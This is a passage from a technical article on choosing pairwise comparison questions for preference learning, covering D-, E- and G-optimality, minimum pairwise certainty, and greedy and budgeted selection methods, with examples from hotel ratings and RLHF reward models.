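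They tried the method on film ratings from Yahoo!, treating two ratings by the same user as a comparison of the two films. Removing films with fewer than ten ratings left 2,367 films and about 8.3 million comparisons, but the algebraic connectivity was only 154, against an upper limit of about 7,035 for that many comparisons. Adding 832 well-chosen comparisons, or 0.01% of the total, raised it to 333, while adding the same number at random left it at 154. Most of the gain came from connecting two parts of the collection that had few links between them. The gain slowed as those parts became better connected, with the first 416 comparisons raising the connectivity to 298 and the other 416 raising it to 333.

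That result covers only the criterion, and a higher eigenvalue need not mean a better ranking. Osting and colleagues also tested the rankings in a simulation based on the schedule of American college football, where teams mostly play within their own conference. Choosing games to increase the eigenvalue gave more accurate strength estimates and rankings than choosing them at random. They recommend scheduling more games between conferences.

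### Rings and stars

D- and E-optimality differ most when comparisons are scarce. Suppose there are ten alternatives and ten comparisons, each with an information weight of 1. The D-optimal design is a ring in which each alternative is compared with two neighbours. One E-optimal design compares three alternatives with each other, forming a triangle, and compares each of the other seven once with the same corner of that triangle.

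| Design | Ways to connect all ten using nine comparisons | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest margin variance | Average margin variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 10 | 0.38 | 2.5 | 1.83 |
| Triangle with seven attached | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.65 |

The second column determines the ranking by D-optimality, as in the three-way example. On a ring, two opposite alternatives are five comparisons apart in either direction, so errors accumulate between them. In the triangle design, a common reference keeps every alternative within two comparisons of every other. But seven of the alternatives are each connected by a single comparison, and losing any of those would cut an alternative off, whereas the ring would stay connected after losing any one comparison.

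Bailey and Cameron prove these results for designs with as many comparisons as alternatives. With nine or more alternatives, ranking these designs by D-optimality essentially reverses their ranking by E-optimality or average variance. They report that this shocked statisticians, who were used to agricultural trials with three or four plots per treatment, where the criteria mostly agree. When every pair has the same information weight, the design is optimal under all three criteria. A preference survey with hundreds of alternatives and a small budget is closer to the sparse case, so the choice of criterion can matter a good deal.

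### Why units matter

Changing the units of price from dollars to cents can change which questions E-optimality chooses, but not which ones D-optimality chooses. Suppose the information from the answers so far is 4 for the weight on guest rating and 1,600 for the weight on price in dollars, with no overlap between the two. The smallest eigenvalue is 4, so the system will ask about guest ratings. If the site records prices in hundreds of dollars instead, every price difference becomes 100 times smaller and the information about its weight 10,000 times smaller. The smallest eigenvalue is now 0.16 and belongs to price, so the system will ask about price, even though the data and the predicted answers are the same.

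The change comes from the length condition, because changing the units changes which combinations have unit length. A "unit-length combination" of a weight per rating point and a weight per dollar has no natural meaning. A designer can put the attributes on a common scale, for instance by dividing each by its standard deviation across the hotels, but this scaling then influences the questions, and the designer must justify it separately. Because of this dependence on units, Bailey and Cameron prefer D-optimality for experiments on quantities of different substances. The problem does not arise when each alternative has its own parameter, since all utilities are then measured in log odds.

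E-optimality still appears in work on reward models. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) uses it to decide how often to sample each possible answer to a prompt. The full distribution of prompts is unknown, so the paper finds the design for a sample of prompts and bounds the error this introduces. The resulting design depends on how the network happens to scale its internal attributes.

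### Criteria for chosen comparisons

*G-optimality* avoids the length condition by minimising the largest variance among a list of predictions. For preference data, the useful predictions are margins, so the criterion becomes the largest value of xᵀM⁻¹x among the difference vectors x of the listed pairs. Because margins do not depend on the units of the attributes, the criterion does not either.

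Listing pairs rather than single alternatives matters because two hotels with almost identical attributes may both have very uncertain utilities, yet nearly all of that uncertainty cancels in the margin between them. *Best-Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2014), which studies how to find the best of several options by sampling them, gives an extreme case in which two options differ slightly in a single attribute. If the attribute is 1 for the first option and 0.9 for the second, the largest variance of a single option is 100 times the variance of their difference. A system that used the variances of single options would keep measuring long after its estimate of the margin was precise.

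The list can contain all pairs or only some of them. In drug trials, statisticians call a design MV-optimal if it minimises the largest variance among the comparisons of interest, such as each dose against a placebo. *Optimal Approximate Designs for Comparison with Control in Dose-Escalation Studies* (2015) warns that its designs would do worse than many others if the aim were to compare every pair of treatments. A travel site must similarly choose whether to compare each hotel only with the current favourite or with every other hotel.

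A maximum is more sensitive than an average to unusual items on the list. One hotel with an extreme price may have the most uncertain margin and lead to questions about it, even if nobody would book it. A-optimality minimises the average margin variance when each alternative has its own parameter. With attributes, the version that averages over predictions is called I- or V-optimality. If the list has only one margin, the criterion becomes c-optimality, which would select the B–C question if only the order of B and C mattered.

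| Criterion | Now | After A–B | After A–C | After B–C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest eigenvalue (higher is better) | 3.000 | 3.124 | 3.105 | 3.000 |
| Largest margin variance (lower is better) | 0.526 | 0.509 | 0.511 | 0.526 |
| Average margin variance (lower is better) | 0.386 | 0.373 | 0.375 | 0.385 |

### When D- and G-optimality coincide

In 1960 Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that D-optimality and G-optimality lead to the same designs under certain conditions. Let each candidate question have a vector ψ, let d be the number of free parameters, and let M be the average of ψψᵀ over the questions, weighted by their shares of the budget. In the form given by *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), the following three statements about a design are equivalent:

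1. It maximises the determinant of M.
2. It minimises the largest value of ψᵀM⁻¹ψ over all candidate questions.
3. The largest value of ψᵀM⁻¹ψ is exactly d.

The third statement gives a simple test. If the largest value exceeds d, the design is not yet optimal, and giving a little more of the budget to the question with that value will improve it.

The theorem requires the components of ψ to be linearly independent, so that some design can estimate all the parameters. The vectors must form a closed and bounded set, as they always do for a finite list of questions. The designer must also be free to divide the budget in any proportions, a condition that fails when there are only a few whole questions to allocate. The ring of ten alternatives is D-optimal among designs with ten whole comparisons, but its largest margin variance is 2.5, compared with 2 for the triangle design. With fractional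 comparisons, the D-optimal design would give each of the 45 pairs an equal share, and every margin variance would be 0.9.

With preference data, an answer contributes p(1−p)xxᵀ to the information rather than xxᵀ. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) covers the family of models that includes Bradley–Terry, where the parameters affect the information only through such weights. The theorem still holds at a given estimate if ψ is defined as √(p(1−p)) x. But its second statement then concerns p(1−p) times the variance of the margin, so a D-optimal design need not minimise the largest variance of the margin.

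In the example, the D-optimal shares calculated earlier give A–C only 14% of 1,000 new questions, and its margin has the largest variance, 0.0285. Giving 40% to A–B, 47% to A–C and 13% to B–C makes the three information weights equal and lowers the largest variance to 0.0203. This second design is also E-optimal, and most of its questions go to the two lopsided pairs because each answer about them provides so little information.

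Mukherjee and colleagues extended the version of the equivalence without p(1−p) to ranked lists, so the complication does not affect their theorem. It matters for anyone who cites the theorem to justify using a D-optimal design with estimated weights to control the worst margin. Liu and colleagues say that researchers have not fully studied how accurate the underlying local approximations are when the reward model is a deep network.

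### Asking about the pair with the widest interval

A simple way to reduce the largest variance is to ask about the pair that has it. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) applies this rule to training language models. Among all pairs of answers to the same prompt, the method picks the pair whose margin has the largest standard deviation, and hence the widest confidence interval, and asks a person to compare the two answers.

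They prove that the regret on the worst prompt shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of questions. The argument has three steps:

1. If the model picks the wrong answer to a prompt, it must have estimated that answer to be at least as good as the best one. The regret is therefore no larger than the error in the estimated margin between the two.
2. With high probability, that error is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the margin. The system always asks about the pair with the largest standard deviation, so the pair it asks about provides a bound for every other pair.
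3. Each answer reduces the uncertainty in the direction of its difference vector. With a limited number of attributes, the system cannot keep finding pairs with large standard deviations, so the average over all its questions must fall.

The bound also grows in proportion to the number of attributes and to √κ, where κ is the largest possible value of 1/(p(1−p)). √κ is about 3 if no margin can exceed 2, and about 12 if margins can reach 5.

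Das and colleagues contrast this with choosing prompts at random. They construct a case in which all prompts but one give information about the same direction, and the remaining prompt depends on a different one. With far fewer questions than prompts, random selection will probably miss that prompt, and the model then picks the wrong answer to it. This is a valid warning about rare prompts, but the result depends on measuring regret at the worst prompt. The model still picks the right answer to every other prompt, so its average regret is close to zero when there are many prompts.

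In experiments, the practical version of the method did much better than random selection. On a task based on film reviews, a reward model trained on 5% of the available pairs was more accurate than one trained on 40% chosen at random. Language models trained with the selected data won about 60% of comparisons against those trained with randomly selected data, on this task and on a dialogue task. The experiments tested no alternative except random selection, so they do not show whether choosing pairs by the widest interval works better than choosing them by the determinant.

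The rule has no term for how predictable the reply is. Das and colleagues criticise an earlier method for choosing the second answer at random, arguing that the first will nearly always win and the reply will reveal little. But their own score can select equally lopsided pairs. Suppose one pair has a margin of 5 and a variance of 1, and another has a margin of 0 and a variance of 0.1. The widest-interval rule chooses the first pair, although one reply about it adds an information weight of only 0.0066. One reply about the second pair increases the determinant almost four times as much.

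The theoretical version includes p(1−p) when it updates the variances, so it would need about 150 answers to halve the variance of the lopsided pair. The practical version leaves out p(1−p) to save computing time, so it would record the variance as halved after a single answer and switch to other pairs, even though that answer provided far less information. It also updates the variances only after each batch, so a batch can contain many nearly identical pairs.

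Without p(1−p), the rule matches one form of D-optimality. *Accelerated Experimental Design for Pairwise Comparisons* (Guo, Dy and colleagues, 2019) treats every comparison as equally predictable, so the determinant grows by a factor of 1 plus the variance of the margin. The best next question is then the pair whose margin has the largest variance, as in the practical version of Das and colleagues' method. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) classifies the method as G-optimal instead. Both labels are reasonable because the equivalence theorem connects the two criteria when p(1−p) is constant.

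### Width without location

Zhao and Jun point out that D- and G-optimality depend on the widths of the confidence intervals for the margins, not on where the intervals lie. The same is true of E-optimality and average variance, apart from the use of estimated margins in p(1−p).

In the example, the 95% interval runs from 0.9 to 3.7 for the A–B margin, from 1.1 to 3.9 for A–C, and from −0.4 to 0.8 for B–C. Only the B–C interval contains zero. It is also the narrowest, and D-optimality and all three criteria in the last table rank B–C as the least useful question. If A's estimated lead over B were 0.1 instead of 2.3 and the information matrix were the same, the current value of each of these criteria would not change. Minimum pairwise certainty accounts for the estimated margins by dividing the size of each one by its standard deviation.

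## Minimum pairwise certainty

The certainty of a comparison is the size of its estimated margin divided by the standard deviation of that margin. For alternatives A and B,

certainty of A–B = |estimated u(A) − estimated u(B)| / √Var(u(A) − u(B)).

Minimum pairwise certainty (MPC) scores a design by the lowest certainty among the pairs that matter. The best design is the one within budget that has the highest score. Azari Soufiani and colleagues proposed the criterion in 2013 for complete rankings. Zhao and colleagues extended it to other goals in 2018 and named it.

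The order of two alternatives can be uncertain because the answers so far provide little information about them, or because their utilities are close together. The variance criteria respond only to the lack of information, while MPC responds to both.

### The likeness to a t-statistic

A t-test divides an estimated difference by its standard error to judge whether the true difference could be zero. Azari Soufiani and colleagues took their certainty ratio from this test. Under the normal approximation, the certainty also determines the probability that the estimated order is right, which is 50% at a certainty of 0, 84% at 1, 97.7% at 2 and 99.9% at 3.

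This probability is easy to confuse with the predicted probability of an answer. In the running example, the model predicts that a respondent will choose B over C 55% of the time, while the probability that B has the higher utility is 73%. Further answers could raise the 73% to nearly 100% even if respondents kept choosing B only 55% of the time.

The ratio has no units, so changing the units of an attribute does not change which questions are chosen. A weak prior on the overall level of the utilities can make E-optimality useless, but it does no harm here because that level cancels out of every margin.

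However, the certainties that MPC produces are not equivalent to t-test results, because a t-test assesses a comparison chosen beforehand. An MPC system picks the lowest of many ratios and then collects data because that ratio was low, so a final value of 2 does not provide the usual guarantee.

*Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) derives a threshold that allows for this kind of adaptive questioning. Its system looks for the best k of n alternatives and stops when the chance of a wrong set is below a chosen level. For each relevant pair, it calculates how far the log-likelihood falls if the model has to reverse the pair's order. Under the normal approximation, this fall is half the squared certainty.

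For a 1% chance of error, the smallest fall must be at least log(100), or 4.6. This corresponds to a certainty of about 3.0, compared with 2.33 for an ordinary one-sided test at the 1% level. Two further terms raise the required fall, and one of them grows as answers accumulate. MPC only ranks the available questions and has no stopping rule.

### The variance in the denominator

Equation 5 of the 2013 paper adds twice the covariance of the two utilities when computing the variance of a margin, but this term should be subtracted. The plus sign is almost certainly a misprint, because the definition just above the equation uses the standard deviation of the difference.

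The sign matters in the running example. With C's utility fixed at zero, the covariance between B and C is zero, so either sign gives the correct variance of 0.105 for their margin. If the analyst fixes A's utility at zero instead, the minus sign still gives 0.105, but the plus sign gives 2. The plus sign would then lower the certainty of B–C from 0.62 to 0.14, even though the choice of which utility to fix should make no difference. Anyone who programs the criterion from the 2013 paper should correct the sign.

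Zhao and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating the variance from the difference vector x, as xᵀΣx. In their model, each weight links one attribute of a person to one attribute of an alternative, such as a traveller's salary to a hotel's price, so three attributes on each side give nine weights. Each entry of x is one attribute of the person multiplied by the difference between the two alternatives in one attribute, so the signs are correct.

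### Which pairs count

The pairs that enter the minimum depend on what the user wants to know. For example, a funding programme that gives the same grant to its best five proposals doesn't need to know the order of those five. Azari Soufiani and colleagues covered the full ranking, and Zhao and colleagues added the other goals in this table, where n is the number of alternatives.

| Goal | Pairs in the minimum | Number of pairs | With n = 10 and k = 3 |
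|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | Every pair | n(n−1)/2 | 45 |
| Best k in order | Every pair with at least one member in the predicted best k | k(k−1)/2 + k(n−k) | 24 |
| Best k in any order | Every pair with one member inside the predicted best k and one outside | k(n−k) | 21 |
| Full rankings of g group members | Every pair, separately for each member | g × n(n−1)/2 | 225 for five members |

If k is 1, the two "best k" rows contain the same pairs, the predicted winner against each of the others.

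To find the least certain comparison in a full ranking, a system only needs to check neighbours in the estimated order. Suppose the order is A, B, C. The A–C margin is the sum of the A–B and B–C margins, and its standard deviation is at most the sum of theirs, so the certainty of A–C is at least as high as the lower of the other two. With 100 hotels, the system checks 99 pairs instead of all 4,950.

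The shortcut fails when the goal is to find an unordered set of the best k alternatives. The steps between an alternative inside the set and one outside it may include pairs whose order does not matter, and those pairs may have very low certainties.

The two papers define a group's preferences differently. The 2013 criterion for group choice uses only the intrinsic utilities, which are the same for everyone. Learning how salary affects the weight on price is then useful only if it also makes the intrinsic utilities more precise.

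For an individual, Azari Soufiani and colleagues use the total utility for someone with that person's attributes. For a population, they would calculate the minimum for each kind of person and average the results. This average is usually too hard to compute, so their experiments used the group criterion even when they aimed to predict individual rankings, and did not test the individual version of MPC.

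Zhao and colleagues treat each group member's preferences separately. Their motivating example is a small panel, the "key group", making a hiring decision. They take the lowest certainty over all pairs of candidates and all panel members, and a voting rule then combines the members' estimated preferences. One member who is nearly indifferent between two candidates can therefore determine the next question, even though the result of the vote may not depend on how that member ranks them.

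### The example under different goals

In the running example, A–B and A–C both have a standard deviation of 0.73. Their margins are 2.3 and 2.5, so their certainties are 3.17 and 3.45. B–C has a standard deviation of 0.32 and a margin of 0.2, so its certainty is 0.62. The next table shows the effect of one more question if the estimated margins stayed the same.

| Certainty of | Now | After A–B | After A–C | After B–C |
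|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 3.170 | 3.239 | 3.217 | 3.172 |
| A–C | 3.446 | 3.506 | 3.509 | 3.448 |
| B–C | 0.616 | 0.617 | 0.617 | 0.624 |

A full ranking depends on all three pairs, and B–C is the least certain. Comparing B with C raises that pair's certainty from 0.616 to 0.624, while the other two questions barely change it. A system using MPC therefore asks about B and C, whereas D- and E-optimal systems ask about A and B.

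If only the best alternative matters, the minimum no longer includes B–C, because neither B nor C is the predicted winner. A–B is now the weakest comparison, and comparing A with B raises its certainty the most, so the MPC system asks the same question as the other two. But A–B already has a certainty of 3.17, which means a 0.08% chance that B is better than A, so someone who only needs the winner might reasonably stop here.

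If the user wants the best two in any order, the relevant pairs are A–C and B–C, and the system asks about B and C again.

The full-ranking version would also keep choosing B–C. If the estimates did not change, it would choose that pair more than 1,000 times before the pair's certainty reached that of A–B. Whether two nearly equal alternatives warrant so many questions depends on how serious an error in their order would be.

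### The comparison to settle and the question to ask

So far, the best question has always been to compare the two alternatives in the weakest pair. That need not be so. An answer about any pair can reduce the variance of the target margin, meaning the margin of the comparison that the system is trying to settle. If h is the value of p(1−p) for the question, then

fall in the target's variance = h × Cov(target margin, question margin)² / (1 + h × Var(question margin)).

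A question is useful if its answer is hard to predict and errors in its margin covary with errors in the target margin. Comparing A with B reveals little about the B–C margin because the A–B and B–C margins covary only weakly and the answer is fairly predictable.

As long as B–C remains the weakest comparison, MPC ranks questions the same way as c-optimality for the B–C margin. The two criteria differ in that MPC's target can change.

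When each alternative has its own parameter, an indirect question can beat the direct one only if its answer is less predictable. This is because, in the circuit from the first section, if a current enters at one alternative of the target pair and leaves at the other, no two junctions can differ in voltage by more than those two. The covariance in the formula is therefore never larger than the variance of the target margin.

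Shared attributes remove this limit. Suppose two hotels differ only in that one is 2 minutes closer to Times Square, and each minute saved is currently estimated to add 0.1 utility. The margin is 0.2, so the answer to a direct comparison is hard to predict, but the difference vector is very short. A comparison between two other hotels that differ only by 24 minutes has a margin of 2.4. Its answer is fairly predictable, but it provides about 44 times as much information about the weight on travel time, and hence about the order of the original two hotels.

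This gain depends on the weighted sum being right. If visitors do not notice a 2-minute difference but strongly dislike a 24-minute one, a precise answer about the longer difference is little help in estimating how they feel about the shorter one.

Research on linear bandits treats this separation as part of the problem. In a linear bandit, each option's average reward is a weighted sum of its attributes, and the learner estimates the weights by sampling options. *Nearly Optimal Best Arm Identification for Semiparametric Bandits* (2026) distinguishes source options, which the learner can sample, from target options, among which it must find the best.

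The two sets need not overlap. If the true weights were known, according to *Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits* (2019), the ideal shares of the budget would minimise the largest value of

(variance of the difference from the best option) / (size of that difference)².

This fraction is 1 divided by the squared certainty, so minimising its largest value is the same as maximising the lowest certainty between the best option and any competitor. MPC for a single winner has the same goal but uses estimated margins instead of the true ones.

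*Fully adaptive algorithm for pure exploration in linear bandits* (2017) criticizes reducing the largest variance among all pairs, because a learner looking for the best option needs only the differences from that option, and needs more samples for close competitors than for distant ones. *Best-Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* gives an example where two options have attribute vectors pointing in the same direction. The learner should sample only the one with the longer vector, because sampling that one gives a better estimate of the weight that determines which option is best.

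Goldberger and Rudi make the same distinction for pairwise comparisons. To find the best five of 100 alternatives, their system may ask about any of the 4,950 pairs, but its targets are only the 475 pairs with one member in the best five and one outside.

Zhao and colleagues separate the people questioned from the people who decide, as well as separating pairs. In the version they study, panel members decide but the system questions only other employees, the "regular group", so it never asks directly about the comparisons it is meant to settle. These employees' answers are useful to the extent that the recorded attributes explain why people's preferences differ. If a panel member has an unusual preference that the attributes do not capture, asking more employees will not reveal it, and the calculated certainty will be too high.

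### The lookahead keeps the estimates fixed

The elicitation loop of Azari Soufiani and colleagues scores each question at the current estimates. For MPC, scoring a question therefore updates the denominators of the certainties but not the numerators.

A real answer also changes the numerators, often by much more than the denominators. In the example, the lookahead predicts that one more comparison of B with C will raise the certainty from 0.616 to 0.624. If the respondent chooses B, the estimated margin grows and the certainty rises to about 0.77. If the respondent chooses C, the margin shrinks and the certainty falls to about 0.45.

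The average of these two results, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.624, so the lookahead's prediction is correct on average. The changes in the estimate cancel out as long as neither answer can reverse the estimated order.

The cancellation fails when the estimated margin is close to zero. Suppose B and C had equal estimates, so that their certainty was zero. One comparison of B with C would raise it to about 0.16, whichever way the respondent answered. But if the margin were treated as fixed, the certainty would stay at zero after any question, so every question would get the same score.

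Exact ties are quite likely early on, for instance when two alternatives have the same record against the same opponents. If every utility estimate starts at zero, MPC cannot select the first question, which is one reason to begin with a batch of random questions. A more thorough but slower remedy is to refit the model for each possible answer, as Pfeiffer and colleagues did.

In *Ranking and Selection as Stochastic Control*, Peng, Chong and colleagues (2017) use the same shortcut to find the best of several simulated systems, such as alternative factory designs, by running each simulation many times. For each competitor, they divide its estimated difference from the leading system by the standard deviation of that difference, then square the result. The lowest of these values is the score for the data. To predict the effect of another run, they assume its result will equal its expected value,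 which leaves the estimated means unchanged.

For independent, normally distributed results, they prove that this rule eventually finds the best system and that the shares of runs converge to the best possible ones, so the shortcut does no lasting harm in that setting. The proof does not cover yes-or-no answers or shared attributes, and long-run convergence does not guarantee good results after only 20 questions.

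Zhao and colleagues point to earlier work on active search showing that a rule that looks only one question ahead can be arbitrarily worse than one that plans two or more steps ahead.

### The minimum can jump between pairs

Suppose two pairs of hotels, B–C and D–E, are tied for the lowest certainty at 0.5, and earlier answers connect the pairs only through one other hotel. If each hotel has its own parameter, a question about B and C raises their certainty but leaves D–E at 0.5. The minimum does not change, so the question scores no better than one that helps neither pair. Asking about D and E has the same problem.

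The method normally produces such ties. Raising the lowest certainty eventually brings it level with the next lowest, and the two pairs then alternate as the least certain. In the best long-run allocation that Peng and colleagues describe, the ratio is the same for every competitor of the best system.

A practical system can break ties by comparing the next-lowest certainty, or plan a batch of questions that raises the certainty of both tied pairs. Deciding how to divide a large budget among questions is harder, because the minimum has a kink wherever two pairs are tied, and ordinary optimisation methods rely on the function being smooth.

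Goldberger and Rudi deal with the kinks by treating the problem as a game. A designer divides the questions among all pairs to raise the weighted average of the pairs' scores. An adversary divides weight among the pairs that cross the boundary of the best k, moving it to those with the lowest scores. For fixed weights, the average changes smoothly with the designer's shares.

The system evaluates one randomly chosen boundary pair per round, because scoring every pair after each answer would be slow. The adversary's weights are then a running record of which pairs are the bottlenecks.

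### Early estimates can pick the wrong best k

In a "best k" version of MPC, the pairs that count depend on the predicted best k, which may be wrong after only a few answers. If it is wrong, at least one alternative in the predicted set has a lower utility than one outside it. The minimum is taken over pairs that include this one, so further questions can still reveal the error. But if the pair's certainty is too high, the system asks about other pairs instead.

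Suppose a travel site wants to find the best three hotels. The hotels in third and fourth place have the same figures as B and C in the example, with a certainty of 0.62. Another hotel belongs in the top three but did badly in its first few comparisons, so the estimates place it below the third hotel with a certainty of 1.5. If the estimates did not change, the site would ask roughly 190 questions about the third and fourth hotels before reconsidering the misplaced hotel. An estimated order with a certainty of 1.5 is wrong about 7% of the time, so such errors are not unusual.

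One way to prevent an unlucky start from excluding an alternative for good is to ask some random questions throughout. Goldberger and Rudi recalculate the predicted best k after every answer, but they reserve part of the budget for all pairs equally, so every pair can still be asked about. In their experiments, the reserved share is one over the cube root of the number of questions so far, which falls from half at the eighth question to a tenth at the thousandth.

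The method in *Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits* relies less on early estimates of individual margins. In each round, it chooses samples that reduce the largest variance among the estimated differences between the remaining options. It then drops any option that trails another by more than a threshold and halves the threshold for the next round. The early rounds use some samples on comparisons that turn out to be easy, but the method concentrates on close competitors only after it has measured the larger differences well enough to drop the options that are clearly behind.

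## Choosing questions under a budget

A criterion can score any set of questions, but the system still has to find a good set within the budget. With 100 hotels there are 4,950 pairs, and more than 10¹²⁰ ways to choose 50 of those pairs. Finding the best set is NP-hard under D-, E- and A-optimality, so practical systems look for a good one instead. Most use greedy selection, which repeatedly adds the question that most improves the criterion until the budget runs out. The elicitation loop in the first section is also greedy, with a new answer after each step.

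### Looking one question ahead

Greedy selection, which picks the best question one step ahead, can miss a question whose value comes mainly from the later questions it makes possible. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) measures this in games of Twenty Questions about animals, simulated with the language model GPT-5. After two questions, an average of 28.0 possibilities remained when the first question was chosen greedily, compared with 25.8 when it was chosen by planning two steps ahead. Over three questions, the averages were 20.3 for greedy selection and 18.0 for planning three steps ahead.

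The computation needed to plan ahead grows quickly with the number of questions. With 4,950 pairs, there are about 24.5 million sequences of two questions, each with four possible combinations of answers. Zhao and colleagues cite a proof that even approximating the best long-term plan is computationally hard in the related problem of active search.

A longer plan also has to account for how each answer would change the next choice. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) tests this with an assistant that makes two proposals to a user with a hidden preference between two goals. The best first proposal gives up some immediate value to learn which goal the user prefers. A planner that prepared a different second proposal for each possible response succeeded 81.5% of the time, compared with 55.0% for a one-step planner and 55.5% for a planner that looked two steps ahead but kept its estimate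 of the user's preference fixed. The task is designed to reward planning, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary surveys. However, the usual lookahead for preference questions also keeps its estimates fixed, so extending it by a few steps may achieve little.

One-step choice is often good enough. *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients* (2026), which is about choosing measurements to buy before making a prediction, gives three conditions, any of which can make one-step choice nearly or exactly optimal: the measurements contribute almost independently to the prediction, earlier results hardly affect which measurement is best next, or all the measurements cost about the same. D-optimality comes fairly close to meeting the second condition, because answers affect its scores only through p(1−p). Under MPC, a single answer can change which pair is the weakest,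 so planning ahead is more useful.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) studies a system that can ask a user five questions to learn how much each of 15 criteria matters to them. The paper argues that planning ahead would add little, because five one-step strategies scored within 0.04 of one another. This evidence is indirect, since none of the strategies planned ahead. According to the paper, planning should matter more when the budget is much smaller relative to the number of criteria, when a few criteria matter far more than the rest, or when the system has a weaker model of its users.

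### Diminishing returns

Under D-optimality, a question with information weight h adds log(1 + h × variance of the margin) to the logarithm of the determinant. Answers to other questions can only lower that variance, so asking the question later never adds more than asking it now, a property called submodularity.

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that greedy selection then achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the largest possible gain. Suppose the best set contains K questions. At any step, adding all of them to the questions already chosen would at least close the gap between the current score and the best one. Because returns diminish, their separate gains add up to at least that gap, so at least one of them closes 1/K of it or more. The greedy choice closes at least as much. After K choices, at most (1 − 1/K)^K of the original gap is left, which is never more than 37%.

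The 63% guarantee applies to the logarithm of the determinant, so if the best set would multiply the determinant by 1,000, greedy selection multiplies it by at least about 79. The guarantee assumes that p(1−p) stays fixed, so it covers only a set of questions chosen from one set of estimates. If a new answer shows that a supposedly lopsided pair is close, the value of asking about that pair can rise.

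E-optimality does not have this property. When all three pairs in the running example have an information weight of 9, the smallest eigenvalue is 27, and no single question raises it. Adding a unit of information about A–B and then one about A–C raises it to 28, so the second unit is worth more than the first.

Greedy selection still often works well for A- and E-optimality. *Approximate Supermodularity Bounds for Experimental Design* (Chamon and Ribeiro, 2017) explains why by showing that both criteria come closer to diminishing returns as each measurement becomes noisier relative to the prior. In the limit, their guarantees approach the 63% that holds for exact diminishing returns. Preference questions are a fairly favourable case because one comparison reveals little.

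However, Chamon and Ribeiro's guarantee for A-optimality weakens as answers accumulate. If every utility has a prior precision of 1, the bound guarantees only that 20 greedily chosen comparisons achieve at least about 23% of the best possible reduction in total variance. Chamon and Ribeiro say that typical results are better than the bound. Their proofs require a prior, so they do not cover the running example, which has none.

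### Criteria based on a minimum

The problem is more serious for MPC. *Selecting Observations against Adversarial Objectives* (Krause, McMahan and colleagues) shows that greedy selection can do arbitrarily badly when the score is the minimum of several quantities, even if each quantity has diminishing returns.

Krause and colleagues' example applies to two comparisons tied for weakest. Suppose both start with a score of 0 and the budget allows two questions. One question raises the first comparison to 1, and another raises the second to 1. Two others each raise both comparisons by 0.01. A greedy system picks the last two, because neither of the first two would raise the minimum on its own. It ends with a minimum of 0.02, while asking the first two would have given a minimum of 1. Krause and colleagues also prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a tiny fixed fraction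 of the best minimum in every such problem without exceeding the budget.

Their remedy, an algorithm called SATURATE, turns the minimum into an average. In terms of MPC, it would work as follows:

1. Choose a target certainty.
2. Cap each comparison's certainty at the target and take the average of the capped values.
3. Select questions greedily to raise this average until every comparison reaches the target.
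4. If this takes more questions than the budget allows, lower the target. Otherwise, raise it and try again.

Improving either of two tied comparisons now raises the score until that comparison reaches the target. The resulting minimum is at least as high as the best possible within the budget, provided the system may exceed that budget by a factor that grows logarithmically.

Krause and colleagues tested SATURATE without letting it exceed the budget. They used it to choose among 167 locations for rainfall sensors, aiming to reduce the largest remaining variance. SATURATE did far better than greedy selection. It came close to a carefully tuned random search and beat it with 30 or more sensors. On larger problems, it was also 5 to 10 times faster than the random search.

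The guarantee does not automatically apply to MPC, because certainty about a single comparison need not have diminishing returns. Without a prior, comparing A with B gives no information about the A–C margin when nothing connects B to C, but the same question becomes useful once answers connect them.

Zhao and Jun use a simpler rule that needs no search over the effects of questions. They compute a confidence interval for each margin and ask about the pair whose interval would have to shrink the most to exclude zero. This amount is half the interval's width minus the absolute value of the estimated margin. With 95% intervals, it is 0.44 for B–C in the example and negative for the other two pairs, so the system asks about B and C, as it would under full-ranking MPC.

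The two rules can disagree because MPC divides the margin by the standard deviation, while Zhao and Jun's rule subtracts the margin from the half-width of the interval. Suppose another pair has a margin of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Its certainty is 1, compared with 0.62 for B–C, so MPC still selects B–C. But its interval must shrink by 0.96 to exclude zero, so Zhao and Jun's rule selects this pair first. Their rule is therefore less likely to use many questions on a near tie that the system has already measured well.

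### Faster greedy selection

Even the greedy method is slow when there are millions of candidate questions. Guo and colleagues speed it up for D-optimal comparisons. Their algorithm takes N alternatives with d attributes, any existing data and the number of comparisons to select. At each step, it selects the pair whose margin has the largest variance. Calculating each variance directly takes about d² multiplications. With 15,000 alternatives and 400 attributes, that means 160,000 multiplications for each of about 112 million pairs.

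After selecting a pair, the algorithm uses the formula given under MPC for the fall in a target's variance to update every other margin, with h equal to 1 because the method leaves out p(1−p). The covariance in that formula is the difference between two numbers, one for each alternative in the pair being updated. Because all the pairs come from the same 15,000 alternatives, the algorithm computes only 15,000 of these numbers per step, then updates each pair with a few simple operations.

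Because returns diminish, a pair's old score is an upper limit on its current score, so the algorithm doesn't have to recompute every score at each step. It starts from the top of the old list and stops when an updated score is higher than all the remaining old scores. This "lazy" version helps most when there are many attributes, because the leading candidates then tend to stay near the top from one step to the next.

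On the data set with 112 million pairs, the fastest version took less than an hour, while the direct method took more than ten days. Both select the same comparisons. The shortcut also works with estimated values of p(1−p), as long as they stay fixed during selection.

### Randomised Frank–Wolfe

Asking annotators to rank answers can make the list of candidate questions far longer. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose which ten of 100 answers to show. In *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024) look for the D-optimal way to divide the budget among these subsets. Their work extends the Dope method of Mukherjee and colleagues to problems with too many candidates to list in practice.

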